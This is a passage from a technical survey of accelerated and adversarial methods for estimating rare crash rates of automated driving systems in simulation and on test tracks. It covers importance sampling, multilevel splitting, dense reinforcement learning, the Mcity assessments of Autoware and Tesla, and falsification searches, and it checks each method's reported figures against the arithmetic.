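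No inequality protects against a wrong operational distribution. If hard scenarios really made up 2 in 10,000 of use, the true failure rate would be two in a million, but the test would still give one in a million with the same narrow interval. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses this problem for simulated traffic. For an unbiased crash rate, simulated drivers must behave like real ones from moment to moment, and dangerous events must occur as often as they really do. A simulator built from recordings of ordinary driving may get the frequency of dangerous events wrong because the recordings contain so few of them. The method therefore gives simulated drivers a small probability of making each type of human error, then adjusts these probabilities until each type of crash occurs about as often in the simulator as in crash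 data. The adjustment assumes that crashes increase in proportion to errors, which holds only for small changes, so it must be done in repeated steps.

### The ideal proposal

One proposal would make the variance zero. It is the operational distribution restricted to failures:

q*(x) = p(x) × F(x) / r

Every test drawn from this distribution produces a failure with a weight of exactly r, the failure rate, so a single test would give the rate with no error.

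Nobody can use this proposal, because its formula contains r, the failure rate that the test is supposed to find. Drawing from it would also require knowing in advance which scenarios make the system fail, and a tester who knew that would not need to run the system. It is still a useful target, and most practical methods try to approximate it.

If the system or its surroundings behave randomly, the same scenario can cause a failure in one test and not in another. The best proposal for this case, which Corso and colleagues take from work by Uesato and colleagues, draws each scenario in proportion to its probability in use times the square root of its chance of causing a failure. A scenario that causes a failure one time in 10,000 then gets a hundredth as many draws as an equally common one that always does. This is more than its contribution to the failure rate would suggest, because its failures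 are harder to measure. No proposal can remove all the variance in this case. In the worked example, if the system fails at random in 1% of its attempts at any hard scenario, at least 9,500 tests are needed. If it always fails in the same 1% of hard scenarios, the ideal proposal would draw only those.

Earlier versions of the system can help locate failures. A half-trained driving program fails much more often than the finished one, and often in related ways. Uesato and colleagues trained a model on the failures of weaker versions to predict where the final version would fail, then used its predictions to build the proposal distribution.

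### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from the tests. The tester first chooses a family of distributions with a few adjustable parameters, such as the exponential distributions, which differ only in their mean. The goal is to find the member q of this family that is closest to the ideal proposal q*. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over scenarios x drawn from q*.

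The ideal is unknown, but substituting its formula into the divergence turns r into a constant that does not affect the answer. Minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing

Σ p(x) × F(x) × log q(x)

The tester can estimate this sum from tests already run by fitting the family to the observed failures and counting each failure according to its weight. For an exponential family, the new mean is the weighted average of the failing values.

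This leaves the problem of getting started, because the first batch of tests will probably contain no failures. The solution is to begin with an easier definition of failure and tighten it:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, starting with the operational distribution or something close to it, and run them.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failing, and set a temporary threshold that the most dangerous 10% cross. Corso and colleagues give 1% to 20% as the usual range. If the threshold is already past actual failure, use actual failure instead.
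3. Fit the family to the runs that crossed the threshold, counting each by its weight.
4. Repeat with the fitted distribution as the new proposal, until the threshold reaches actual failure.
5. Draw a fresh set of scenarios from the final proposal and calculate the weighted estimate.

For example, suppose that a single number x measures how dangerous a cut-in is. In real traffic x follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the car crashes whenever x is above 14. The failure rate is e^(−14), or 0.83 in a million. Leaving aside random variation between batches, the method proceeds as follows:

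| Round | Mean of the proposal | Threshold | Weighted average beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 14 (actual failure) | 15 |

The final proposal has a mean of 15, and 39% of its draws end in a crash. The formula for n gives about 1,800 draws to measure the failure rate to within 20%, compared with 115 million for passive testing. The search would add 3,000 runs if each round used a thousand.

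The example is easy because things get worse in only one direction and the family of distributions includes one of roughly the right shape. If the car also crashed for an unrelated reason, an exponential distribution fitted to the first kind of crash might almost never produce the second.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids having to choose a family. It dates from work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, and it treats a rare failure as the last in a chain of events that are each fairly common given the one before. To crash, a car must first come within ten meters of another vehicle, then within five, then within one. The failure rate is the product of the probabilities of these steps:

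r = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

In the adaptive version that Corso and colleagues describe, the algorithm chooses the levels as it runs. It draws a batch of scenarios from the operational distribution, runs them, and sets the first level so that, for example, the most dangerous 10% are past it. It discards the rest and copies the remaining scenarios until the batch is back to its original size. It then changes each copy slightly at random, several times over, so that the batch doesn't contain only duplicates. This random walk should keep the scenarios past the current level and keep their relative probabilities the same as in real use. The algorithm then runs the new scenarios, sets the next level, and continues until the level reaches actual failure.

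In the example with the exponential distribution, each level that keeps 10% of the batch raises the threshold by 2.3. After six levels the threshold is 13.8, and 83% of the scenarios above it are also above 14. The estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.83, or 0.83 in a million.

If the scenarios at each level were independent, measuring this rate to within 20% would take a batch of about 5,200 scenarios and roughly 36,000 runs in total. In practice the total is a multiple of that, because checking each step of the random walk takes a run. Splitting therefore needs many more runs than the cross-entropy method in this example, though still far fewer than passive testing. Its advantage is that a failure ten times as rare requires only one more level and a somewhat larger batch, while passive testing would need ten times as many runs.

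*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) states this more generally. For a fixed number of samples, the relative variance of adaptive splitting grows with log(1/r), where r is the failure rate, while that of random sampling grows with 1/r. Splitting is also unbiased and can follow several separate kinds of failure at once, though it can miss one if the batch is small or the random walk cannot move between them.

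Norden and colleagues applied it to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system made by Comma AI, in simulated highway traffic. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that random sampling would have needed. Drivers had by then covered more than 10 million miles with OpenPilot, which at that rate would mean more than 8,000 failures, yet they knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Both can be true because a person supervises OpenPilot and can take over. But it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from attentive drivers and how much from simulated traffic that was harsher than real traffic.

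### Two early driving studies

Ding Zhao's group at the University of Michigan applied the cross-entropy method to the cut-in. They used data from a recording project in Ann Arbor, in which 98 sedans had sensors that could measure other vehicles' lane changes. The sedans recorded 403,581 lane changes, and the gap was closing in about 173,600 of them. The group described each one by the speed of the vehicle changing lanes, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The car under test was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and an automatic emergency brake based on a 2011 Volvo.

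They estimated how often a cut-in would lead to a conflict, a crash or an injury. They counted a conflict when the car entered a zone around the other vehicle that reached 30 feet behind its bumper. To estimate the conflict rate, importance sampling needed 364 simulated lane changes and random sampling needed 5,900. Both figures are for a half-width of 20% at 80% confidence, a looser standard that requires about 41 failures instead of 96.

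Zhao and colleagues also converted the results into miles and give these figures in their abstract. The accelerated tests covered about 2,800 times fewer miles for conflicts, 11,700 times fewer for crashes and 18,600 times fewer for injuries. Most of the reduction came from skipping the road between lane changes, which a passive tester with the same simulator could also do. Drivers in the recordings went 7.64 miles between lane changes of this kind, while a simulated conflict test covered only about 0.045 miles, a reduction by a factor of about 170. Importance sampling accounts for the remaining factor of 16 for conflicts. If crash tests covered about as much road as conflict tests, importance sampling accounts for a factor of around 70 for crashes, which fits the general rule that the method helps more when failures are rarer.

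The count of 364 runs also excludes the search for the proposal, which took ten rounds of 100 lane changes. If one such search is included, the reduction in runs for conflicts falls from sixteenfold to about fourfold. The search matters less for rarer events because it is a small part of a much larger total.

Two years later, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a much larger problem. The simulation covered about two kilometers of Interstate 80 in California, with the car under test and five other vehicles. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other five. A scenario consisted of every vehicle's starting position, direction and speed, plus 404 network parameters that determined how the others drove, around 500 dimensions in total. A run counted as dangerous if the time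 to collision ever fell below a threshold.

They tested one driving program that relied on lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and another that also used camera images. The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling. These proposals tended to box the car in and made the vehicles behind it about 20% faster. The reported speedup of 10 to 300 times over road testing, per processor, comes partly from a simulator that ran up to 30 times faster than real time.

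The standard errors show that the gain was modest. At the strictest threshold for the lidar program, 100,000 runs from the learned proposal gave an estimate of 19.8 ± 8.9 dangerous runs per million, and 100,000 random runs gave 20 ± 14. But learning that proposal had taken 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If O'Kelly and colleagues had spent all 600,000 runs on random sampling, the standard error would have been around 5 per million, lower than the active method's. The comparison was fairer for the program with the camera, because the search used only 20,000 runs. There, 50,000 runs from the learned proposal gave 59 ± 18 per million, against 113 ± 46 for 50,000 random runs. O'Kelly and colleagues also saw similar behavior with a search a tenth of that size.

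Much of the difficulty comes from the large number of dimensions. When a scenario has many independent quantities, its weight is the product of one ratio per quantity, so small differences compound. Suppose there are 500 normally distributed quantities, and the proposal shifts each by a tenth of a standard deviation. The average weight over all draws is still 1, but the average squared weight is e⁵, or about 150. If the shift is twice as large, the average squared weight is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and the estimate is useless. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept their proposals close to the operational distribution, which kept the weights manageable but limited how many dangerous runs they could produce. They left methods that scale better with dimension to future work.

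### Methods for many dimensions

A tester can choose the scenario step by step as it unfolds instead of fixing it all at the start. If the tester knew the probability of eventual failure from every situation, the ideal rule would be to multiply each possible next event's real-use probability by the factor by which that event changes the probability of failure. When the weights of the individual steps are multiplied together, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so every failing run ends with the same total weight, which is the failure rate from the starting point.

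*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns these probabilities during testing and updates them after every step. In a small grid world where a software agent had to reach its goal without entering a moving patch of lava, the method needed 552 episodes on average to settle on a failure rate of about 4 in 1,000, while random sampling needed 19,306. Researchers have since applied the same idea to traffic, using neural networks that learn when another driver should do something dangerous.

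More recent work replaces simple families of distributions with generative models, the kind of neural network that produces images. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample in many small steps. Each sample was a sequence of 23 sensor errors that might make a car hit another vehicle at an intersection. As in the cross-entropy method, they trained the model repeatedly on its own most dangerous samples. In the rarest of their four scenarios, random simulation had produced 1,028 crashes in 707 million runs. After 16 hours of training on one graphics card, 21% of the diffusion model's samples ended in a crash. The cross-entropy method with a normal distribution produced no crashes, because they were too scattered for that distribution to fit.

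In the other three scenarios, only 0.5% to 1.6% of the diffusion model's samples crashed, which was about the same as for the cross-entropy method and lower in one scenario. But the diffusion model's samples covered more of the range of real crashes, scoring between 0.43 and 0.90 on a measure of this coverage, compared with 0.24 to 0.48 for the cross-entropy method. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) had earlier reported realistic samples on problems with up to 1,200 dimensions.

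A diffusion model can produce realistic failures, but it is hard to use for measuring how often they happen, because weighting a scenario requires q(x), the probability that the proposal would produce it, and a diffusion model gives no easy way to calculate this. Wang and colleagues took their failure rates from the random simulations instead. A normalizing flow is a generative model that lets the tester calculate q(x) exactly. It turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through a chain of reversible functions, which the tester can run backwards from any scenario.

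Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, build a proposal from several such distributions so that each can cover a different kind of failure. The training penalizes overlap between them, since otherwise they might all converge on the same kind. Early on, 30% to 50% of the draws come from a very broad distribution, which may find failures that the learned ones have missed. That share falls to between 5% and 15% by the end. The method needs no initial examples of failure and treats the system as a black box.

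The method was tested on a standard problem with 100 to 300 dimensions and a failure rate of about 4 in 10 million. With 72,000 runs, the estimates had a standard deviation of 6% of their average in 100 dimensions and 13% in 300. Random sampling would need about 800 million runs to match the 6%. Subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, had standard deviations of 23% to 25%. An earlier method with a single flow did nearly as well on this problem. On a different problem with 51 dimensions, its repeated estimates agreed to within about 3% but were less than a quarter of the true rate.

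These numbers are encouraging, but the "system" in each problem is a mathematical formula that a computer can evaluate billions of times, which is how Helal and Elvira knew the right answers. In driving, 72,000 runs of a detailed simulator would take substantial computing time, and somebody would still have to supply p(x) for every way other road users might behave. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) argues that rare-event methods for traffic commonly rely on simplified random models or a few coarse variables, which can make the simulation less realistic.

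## How well does accelerated testing work on whole drives and real vehicles?

A cut-in lasts a few seconds and involves one other vehicle, but a whole drive involves many vehicles that keep making new choices. The weights of those choices multiply, as in the Interstate 80 study. Over 400 meters of highway at 30 meters per second, eight nearby vehicles that each choose a maneuver ten times a second make about 1,070 choices in 13 seconds. Even if the proposal changes each choice only slightly, giving it an average squared weight of 1.02, the average squared weight of the whole drive is more than a billion, which makes the estimate useless.

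The remedy is to change very few of the choices. A choice the tester leaves alone has a weight of 1. If the proposal changes only seven of the 1,070 choices, the average squared weight of the drive falls to 1.15, so the tester can change those seven much more strongly.

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University have built a series of tests on this idea. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) proved that importance sampling can work in many dimensions if only a few variables matter for the rare event and the tester changes only those. Driving seems to meet this condition, because most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. Crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries on American roads in 2018.

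### Natural traffic with a few adversarial moves

The 2021 method starts with a simulation of natural traffic, built from recordings of highway driving in Michigan. At each step a simulated vehicle has 33 possible maneuvers: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, and 31 rates of braking or acceleration. It makes each maneuver as often as the recorded drivers did in the same situation.

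An algorithm then looks for moments when another driver could cause a crash. Once per simulated second, it assigns a criticality score to every maneuver available to each nearby vehicle. The score is the maneuver's probability in ordinary driving multiplied by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. Because that car is a black box, the algorithm estimates the chance of a crash by using standard models of human driving in its place.

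Most of the time, every score is zero and all the traffic drives naturally. When some scores are positive, the algorithm selects the vehicle with the highest total score. That vehicle drives naturally with probability ε, and otherwise makes a maneuver drawn at random in proportion to the scores. All the other vehicles continue to drive naturally. Feng and colleagues call this the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

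Suppose a vehicle in the next lane would cut in dangerously one time in 1,000, its other maneuvers are harmless, and the natural share ε is 0.5. In the test it cuts in with probability 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5, or 0.5005, so a cut-in has a weight of 0.001/0.5005, about 0.002. If the vehicle stays in its lane, the weight is 0.999/0.4995, or 2. A drive with two such cut-ins and then a crash counts as about four millionths of a crash. The natural share also limits the effect of errors in the surrogate, because no single choice can have a weight above 1/ε.

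Feng and colleagues tried this on two simulated cars, one built from standard driving models and one trained by reinforcement learning. The algorithm changed only 1.7% of nearby vehicles' maneuvers in tests of the first car and 1.5% in tests of the second. Measuring the crash rate per 400-meter drive to within 30% took 87,400 drives instead of 44 million for the first car, and 23,200 instead of 141 million for the second. The number of drives fell by factors of about 500 and 6,000. The second car was safer, crashing once in 1.5 million miles compared with once in 510,000 for the first, so the method again helped more when failures were rarer.

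### Learning how often to interfere

In the 2021 method, a person sets ε, which stays fixed throughout the test. But adversarial moves are more useful at some dangerous moments than at others. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the probability of the adversarial move at each critical moment, anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%. The network sets only this probability, and the criticality score still selects the vehicle and the move.

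Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat choices that precede high rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task because of the curse of rarity, so Feng and colleagues changed the training in three ways.

The training program deletes uncritical states, which can teach the network nothing, and joins the remaining states together. A state is uncritical if no available maneuver would change the chance of a crash. In practice, the criticality score is enough to identify these states. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, which let another vehicle change lanes into the car's path 2.8 seconds later. The 28 time steps in between were uncritical. With those steps deleted, the second maneuver comes straight after the first, which makes it much easier for the network to connect both maneuvers with the crash.

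Feng and colleagues tested this step on a simpler task, in which a network controlled eight nearby vehicles and had to cause as many crashes as possible. The editing removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while the same network trained on all the time steps made no progress.

The reward also had to change, because a tester who wants a failure rate needs an estimate with low variance, which is not the same as a large number of crashes. The part of the variance that depends on the proposal q is

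Σ q(x) × w(x)² × F(x)

where x is now a whole drive. If the training drives come from some other distribution b, this sum is the average over those drives of

F(x) × p(x)/q(x) × p(x)/b(x)

The reward is the negative of this product, so it is zero for a drive without a crash and negative for a drive with one. The penalty is largest for crashes that are fairly likely in natural traffic but unlikely under the network's proposal. Training therefore makes the more common kinds of crash more frequent in the test. It cannot do this for every kind at once, because the probabilities must add up to one, so it pushes the network toward the ideal proposal.

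The remaining change is to the source of the training drives. In on-policy training, the current version of the network generates them, so b is the same as q. The network can then avoid the penalty for a crash by making that crash so improbable that it never appears in training. When Feng and colleagues tried on-policy training, crashes became more frequent as training went on, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate.

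An unbiased estimate can still have this problem. Suppose two kinds of crash are equally common in use, but the proposal produces one of them only once in ten million drives. If 100 testers each run 100,000 drives, about 99 of them will never see that kind. They will report about half the true crash rate and think the car safer than it is. The hundredth will report a rate about 50 times too high, which makes the average of all 100 reports correct.

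Feng and colleagues avoided this with off-policy training, in which a fixed rule generates all the training drives. Under their rule, the selected vehicle makes the adversarial move 1% of the time and drives naturally otherwise. They proved that the best rule would concentrate on the crashes that the current network neglects, so the best rule would have to keep changing during training. The fixed rule is a compromise, but it worked in all their experiments.

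### How much testing it saves

The main experiment used 400-meter drives on a simulated two-lane highway. In natural traffic, the car crashed in about one in 6.3 million drives (1.58 × 10⁻⁷). Measuring this rate to within 30% at 90% confidence requires about 30 crashes, which would take 190 million drives. In the adversarial environment, reaching the same precision took about 91,000 drives on average, roughly 2,100 times fewer.

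Before weighting, the crash rate in the adversarial environment was 3.21 × 10⁻³, or one drive in about 310. That is 20,000 times the natural rate, but the number of tests needed fell by only about a tenth of that factor. Because the crashes were weighted unevenly, the method needed more of them, about 290 in 91,000 drives, compared with 30 for passive testing.

The figure of 91,000 excludes training, which ran on 500 processor cores and collected 60,000 time steps in every round. A tester can reuse the trained environment for several cars, though. Feng and colleagues tested a second car in it without retraining and still needed about 1,000 times fewer drives than passive testing.

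They also tried longer drives. These results are for a three-lane highway:

| Length of drive | Passive drives | Accelerated drives | Reduction | Time steps removed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times | 99.70% |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 times | 99.81% |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times | 99.74% |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times | 99.76% |

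The 25-kilometer drive is about as long as an average American commute. At 30 meters per second it has about 8,300 time steps, but the weights stay manageable because only about 20 of those steps are critical. The weights still make longer drives somewhat less efficient to test, since the accelerated test needed about 45,000 kilometers of driving in total with the longest drives, compared with about 18,000 with the shortest.

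The method also worked away from highways. In a simulation of a busy four-armed roundabout in Germany, it needed 3,760 tests. Passive testing would need 8.9 million, about 2,400 times as many.

### What the estimates agree with

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates have the same expected value as those from their own simulation of natural traffic. To check this, they ran 234 million drives in the natural simulation and 3.15 million in the adversarial one. After weighting, the results from the two simulations agreed on overall crash rate, crash type, impact speed and several measures of near misses, within the precision of the test.

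This is good evidence that the weighting works. But at the natural rate, 234 million drives produce only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark is uncertain by about a third, and by more for any single type of crash. The agreement also cannot show that the natural simulation resembles real traffic, because an error there would affect both estimates equally. The 2021 paper compared its natural simulation with the Michigan recordings over about 20,000 kilometers and found similar speeds and gaps between vehicles. At a rate of one crash per 510,000 miles, a simulation of that length would probably contain no crashes.

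The people who made this comparison also built both simulations, and no outside group seems to have repeated it. Feng and colleagues have published their code and processed data, so another group could do so. Work on the method has continued. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) cites another paper from that year that uses dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive tests.

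### A real car among simulated vehicles

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan. One was a 4-kilometer highway loop at the American Center for Mobility. The other was Mcity, a mock town that the University of Michigan built for testing automated vehicles.

The car was real and physically drove, but all the other traffic was simulated. Roadside radio units sent the car's position to the simulator and the simulated vehicles' positions back to the car, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. This let the simulated drivers react to the car and the car brake for them. When it failed to brake, the crash damaged nothing. This arrangement is called augmented reality, and the system could also draw the simulated vehicles into the images from the car's front camera. But Autoware took their positions directly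 from the radio messages, so the trial tested Autoware's decisions and the car's response to them, but not Autoware's ability to detect other vehicles.

The estimate of the crash rate settled to within 30% after about 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. Passive testing would have needed an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. According to the formula for the number of tests, 117 would be enough at Mcity only if at least a fifth of them ended in a simulated crash.

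These reductions exceed a factor of 100,000 and are the source of the upper figure in the paper's abstract, "10³ to 10⁵ times faster". They came from a simplified traffic model, which Feng and colleagues used because the realistic one would still have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group to drive. The factor of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 from the simulations is a better guide to what the method saves in realistic traffic. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the university's announcement, gives both a factor of 1,000 and a 99.99% reduction in test miles, which would be a factor of 10,000.

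### The Mcity assessment of Autoware

The Michigan group has since turned the method into a test that an outside organization could run on a car without access to its software. The group described the test and a trial on a newer version of Autoware in a 2025 preprint, which it revised into two papers in October 2026. The results are in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*.

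The assessment has two parts. The first checks 14 basic skills, such as responding to a cut-in, turning left across oncoming traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. It is called the Driver Licensing Test in the 2025 preprint and the Behavioral Competency Test in the 2026 papers. The second, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in continuous adversarial traffic and estimates its crash rate.

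The competency test is active but not adaptive. For each skill, the testers work out how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve to avoid a crash, and compare this with what human drivers do in recorded traffic. A cut-in case is trivial if it requires braking at no more than 0.27 meters per second squared, and infeasible if it requires more than 7.06. The testers leave out both kinds and sample harder cases more densely. Every remaining case should be survivable, which avoids the false rejections that Li and colleagues complained about. The software attempted each of the 783 cases three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill.

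A car that passes every case for a skill receives a certificate "at a quantifiable confidence level", which was 95% in this trial. Unlike the confidence in the passive-testing formulas, this confidence depends on the assumption, explained in Part I, that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones. The range of cases treated as similar is smaller when the case is hard. In the cut-in example, the method sets the probability of a hidden failure within that range to zero. The 95% is therefore closer to a measure of how thoroughly the cases cover the skill.

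Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. The 2025 preprint gave the number as six in its abstract and eight in its introduction, but its table of results also showed six. They were not the same six, however. Four skills changed sides between the two versions:

| Skill | 2025 result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a cut-in | Failed 14 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane | Failed 7 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
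| Turn left across oncoming traffic | Passed all 53 cases | Failed, with collisions in 2.6% of runs |
| Merge into a roundabout | Passed all 40 cases | Failed, with collisions in 6.7% of runs |

The number of cases changed for three of these skills, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, the collision percentages are more informative than the count of skills passed, because a single collision can change a skill's verdict when collisions are uncommon.

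Autoware failed by a wide margin in some scenarios. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs and an oncoming vehicle that strayed into its lane in 71%. When another vehicle merged into a roundabout ahead of it, Autoware collided in 102 of 222 runs. In 82 of those collisions it had reacted within 1.5 seconds, but it usually braked far too gently. In two supposedly easy cases, Autoware went ahead of the merging vehicle and then slowed down, and the other vehicle hit it from behind every time.

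### The crash rate and the faults

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove laps of a simulated Mcity with intersections, roundabouts and a main road. The testers used the 2021 approach of scoring other drivers' moves and making the dangerous ones more frequent, without the 2023 network. According to the 2025 preprint, the program multiplied the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, capping the result at 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. An error with a natural probability of one in 100,000 would therefore happen 3% of the time at an intersection, with a weight of 1/3,000, and 1% of the time in a roundabout, with a weight of 1/1,000.

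After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. This is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, who crash at a rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or once every 333,000 miles.

Simulated human drivers in the same town crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, very close to the real figure. Liu, Wang and colleagues had tuned the simulated drivers' errors to match Michigan crash data, so the agreement mostly shows that the tuning worked, although they present it as confirmation that the simulation is faithful.

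The factor of 1,000 is rough for other reasons too. The testers gave Autoware the exact position of every other road user, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by a real car failing to detect something. They also excluded laps in which the car got stuck. On the other hand, the simulator counted every collision, even at less than 5 miles per hour, while the human figure comes from crash records, which miss many minor bumps. These differences are unlikely to account for a thousandfold gap.

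With a gap this large, the assessment is a fairly easy test of accelerated testing. A passive tester needs 96 crashes, and Autoware would reach that number in about 32,000 simulated miles. A car that crashes about as often as a person would need about 32 million miles, so acceleration would matter much more for it.

The laps also revealed faults in Autoware. In a small roundabout, it sometimes planned a new path and then froze when another vehicle edged in. This happened only for particular positions of the two vehicles, so a fixed set of scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the testers reported it. At an intersection, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive through. Its prediction software ignored traffic lights, a limitation already documented in its manual.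 When Autoware had the right of way, it did not slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path, which led to several crashes. The first two faults leave a car blocking traffic without hitting anything, so the crash rate alone would not have revealed them.

### The track trials

The group then ran both parts of the assessment at the real Mcity. For the competency test, they used a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. A dummy car and a dummy child rode on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over without damage. Unlike Autoware, the Tesla had to detect the dummies with its own sensors. The testers added only a positioning device to the car, to time the platforms' movements.

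The trial covered two skills, responding to a vehicle turning left across the car's path and to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The Tesla, traveling at about 20 miles per hour, faced five cases of each, with at least one at each level of risk, and passed all ten. Autoware had failed both skills in simulation, but it had faced 99 cases of one and 33 of the other. Even if the Tesla's ten cases had been drawn at random from a larger set, ten passes would only show with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than 26% of that set. The trial does show that the procedure works on a real car, which Liu, Wang and colleagues say was their aim.

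For the Driving Intelligence Test, the Lincoln drove laps of Mcity among simulated vehicles, and Autoware again received their exact positions. The Lincoln had several kinds of crashes, as it had in the full simulation. In one, a simulated driver ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit the other vehicle. The group did not estimate a crash rate from these laps.

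## How do testers search for failures without measuring their rate?

Falsification is the search for any scenario that breaks a requirement. The tester doesn't need to know how often each scenario occurs in use or weight the results, and can stop at the first failure. Falsification therefore needs far fewer runs than estimating the failure rate, but its results support much weaker conclusions.

### Scoring how close a run came

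The tester gives each run a score that is positive if the system met the requirement and negative if it did not, then searches for the scenario with the lowest score. For collisions, Corso and colleagues name as a common choice the miss distance, which is the smallest distance between the two vehicles or aircraft during the run.

Requirements that involve time need a more general score. Testers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change, and calculate a score called robustness from the formula. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between falsification tools that uses requirements of this kind. One of them is that a simulated car's speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 112 has a robustness of 8, and one that peaks at 125 has −5.

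Requirements that combine several conditions are harder to score. Another requirement in the competition says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. A run breaks this requirement if the engine stays below 3,000 and the car reaches 35 within those four seconds. The run's robustness is the larger of two numbers, the engine's peak minus 3,000 and 35 minus the car's top speed in that time. If the engine peaks at 3,500, the score is 500 whether the car reaches 20 or 34, so the score can't guide the search toward higher car speeds. ForeSee, one of the competing tools, avoids this problem by scoring parts of the requirement separately.

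### A search on the cut-in

Return to the car that needs a gap of v/2 + v²/16 meters to avoid a vehicle cutting in at a closing speed of v. Let the score be the actual gap minus the gap needed, which for a safe run is also the miss distance. Suppose the search begins with three random cut-ins:

- 40 meters at 5 meters per second, which scores 35.9
- 30 meters at 12 meters per second, which scores 15
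- 20 meters at 8 meters per second, which scores 12

The search keeps the last of these because it has the lowest score. It then tries four small changes, making the gap 3 meters longer or shorter, or the closing speed 2 meters per second higher or lower. The scores, in that order, are 15, 9, 8.75 and 14.75. The faster cut-in scores lowest, so it becomes the next starting point.

| Round | Starting point | Best change | New score |
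|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m, 8 m/s | 20 m, 10 m/s | 8.75 |
| 2 | 20 m, 10 m/s | 20 m, 12 m/s | 5 |
| 3 | 20 m, 12 m/s | 20 m, 14 m/s | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 m, 14 m/s | 20 m, 16 m/s | −4 (crash) |

The search finds a crash within 16 runs. The last round produces two, including one with a gap of 17 meters at 14 meters per second, which scores −2.25. If the search continued, it would next try 20 meters at 18 meters per second, which scores −9.25. The search counts that as an improvement, but even a car with no reaction delay would need 20.25 meters to stop from that speed, so the crash would not be evidence against the software.

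This simple method can also get stuck at a scenario where every small change raises the score, even if a very different scenario would cause a crash. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse score so that it can escape. A genetic algorithm combines two dangerous scenarios, perhaps taking the gap from one and the speed from the other, but Li and colleagues point out that the combination may not be more dangerous than the original two.

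In the 2026 competition, each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organizers also checked submitted inputs independently, since anyone can rerun a failure. Uniform random sampling found violations of seven of the ten requirements for the car's automatic transmission in every attempt, so those seven hardly needed a clever search.

The speed limit of 120 was much harder to break, and random sampling and three of the tools never did. One of those tools, ATheNA, failed even though its developers had studied the model and written a score by hand that favored heavy throttle and light braking. A newer tool, CRLFal, broke the limit in all ten attempts, after about 31 simulations on average. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the throttle and brake step by step, with a reward at each step for behavior that helps break the limit. The comparison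 isn't quite fair, because CRLFal searched a more restricted set of inputs than the others.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures instead of extreme ones. A learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors or another driver's braking, one step at a time.

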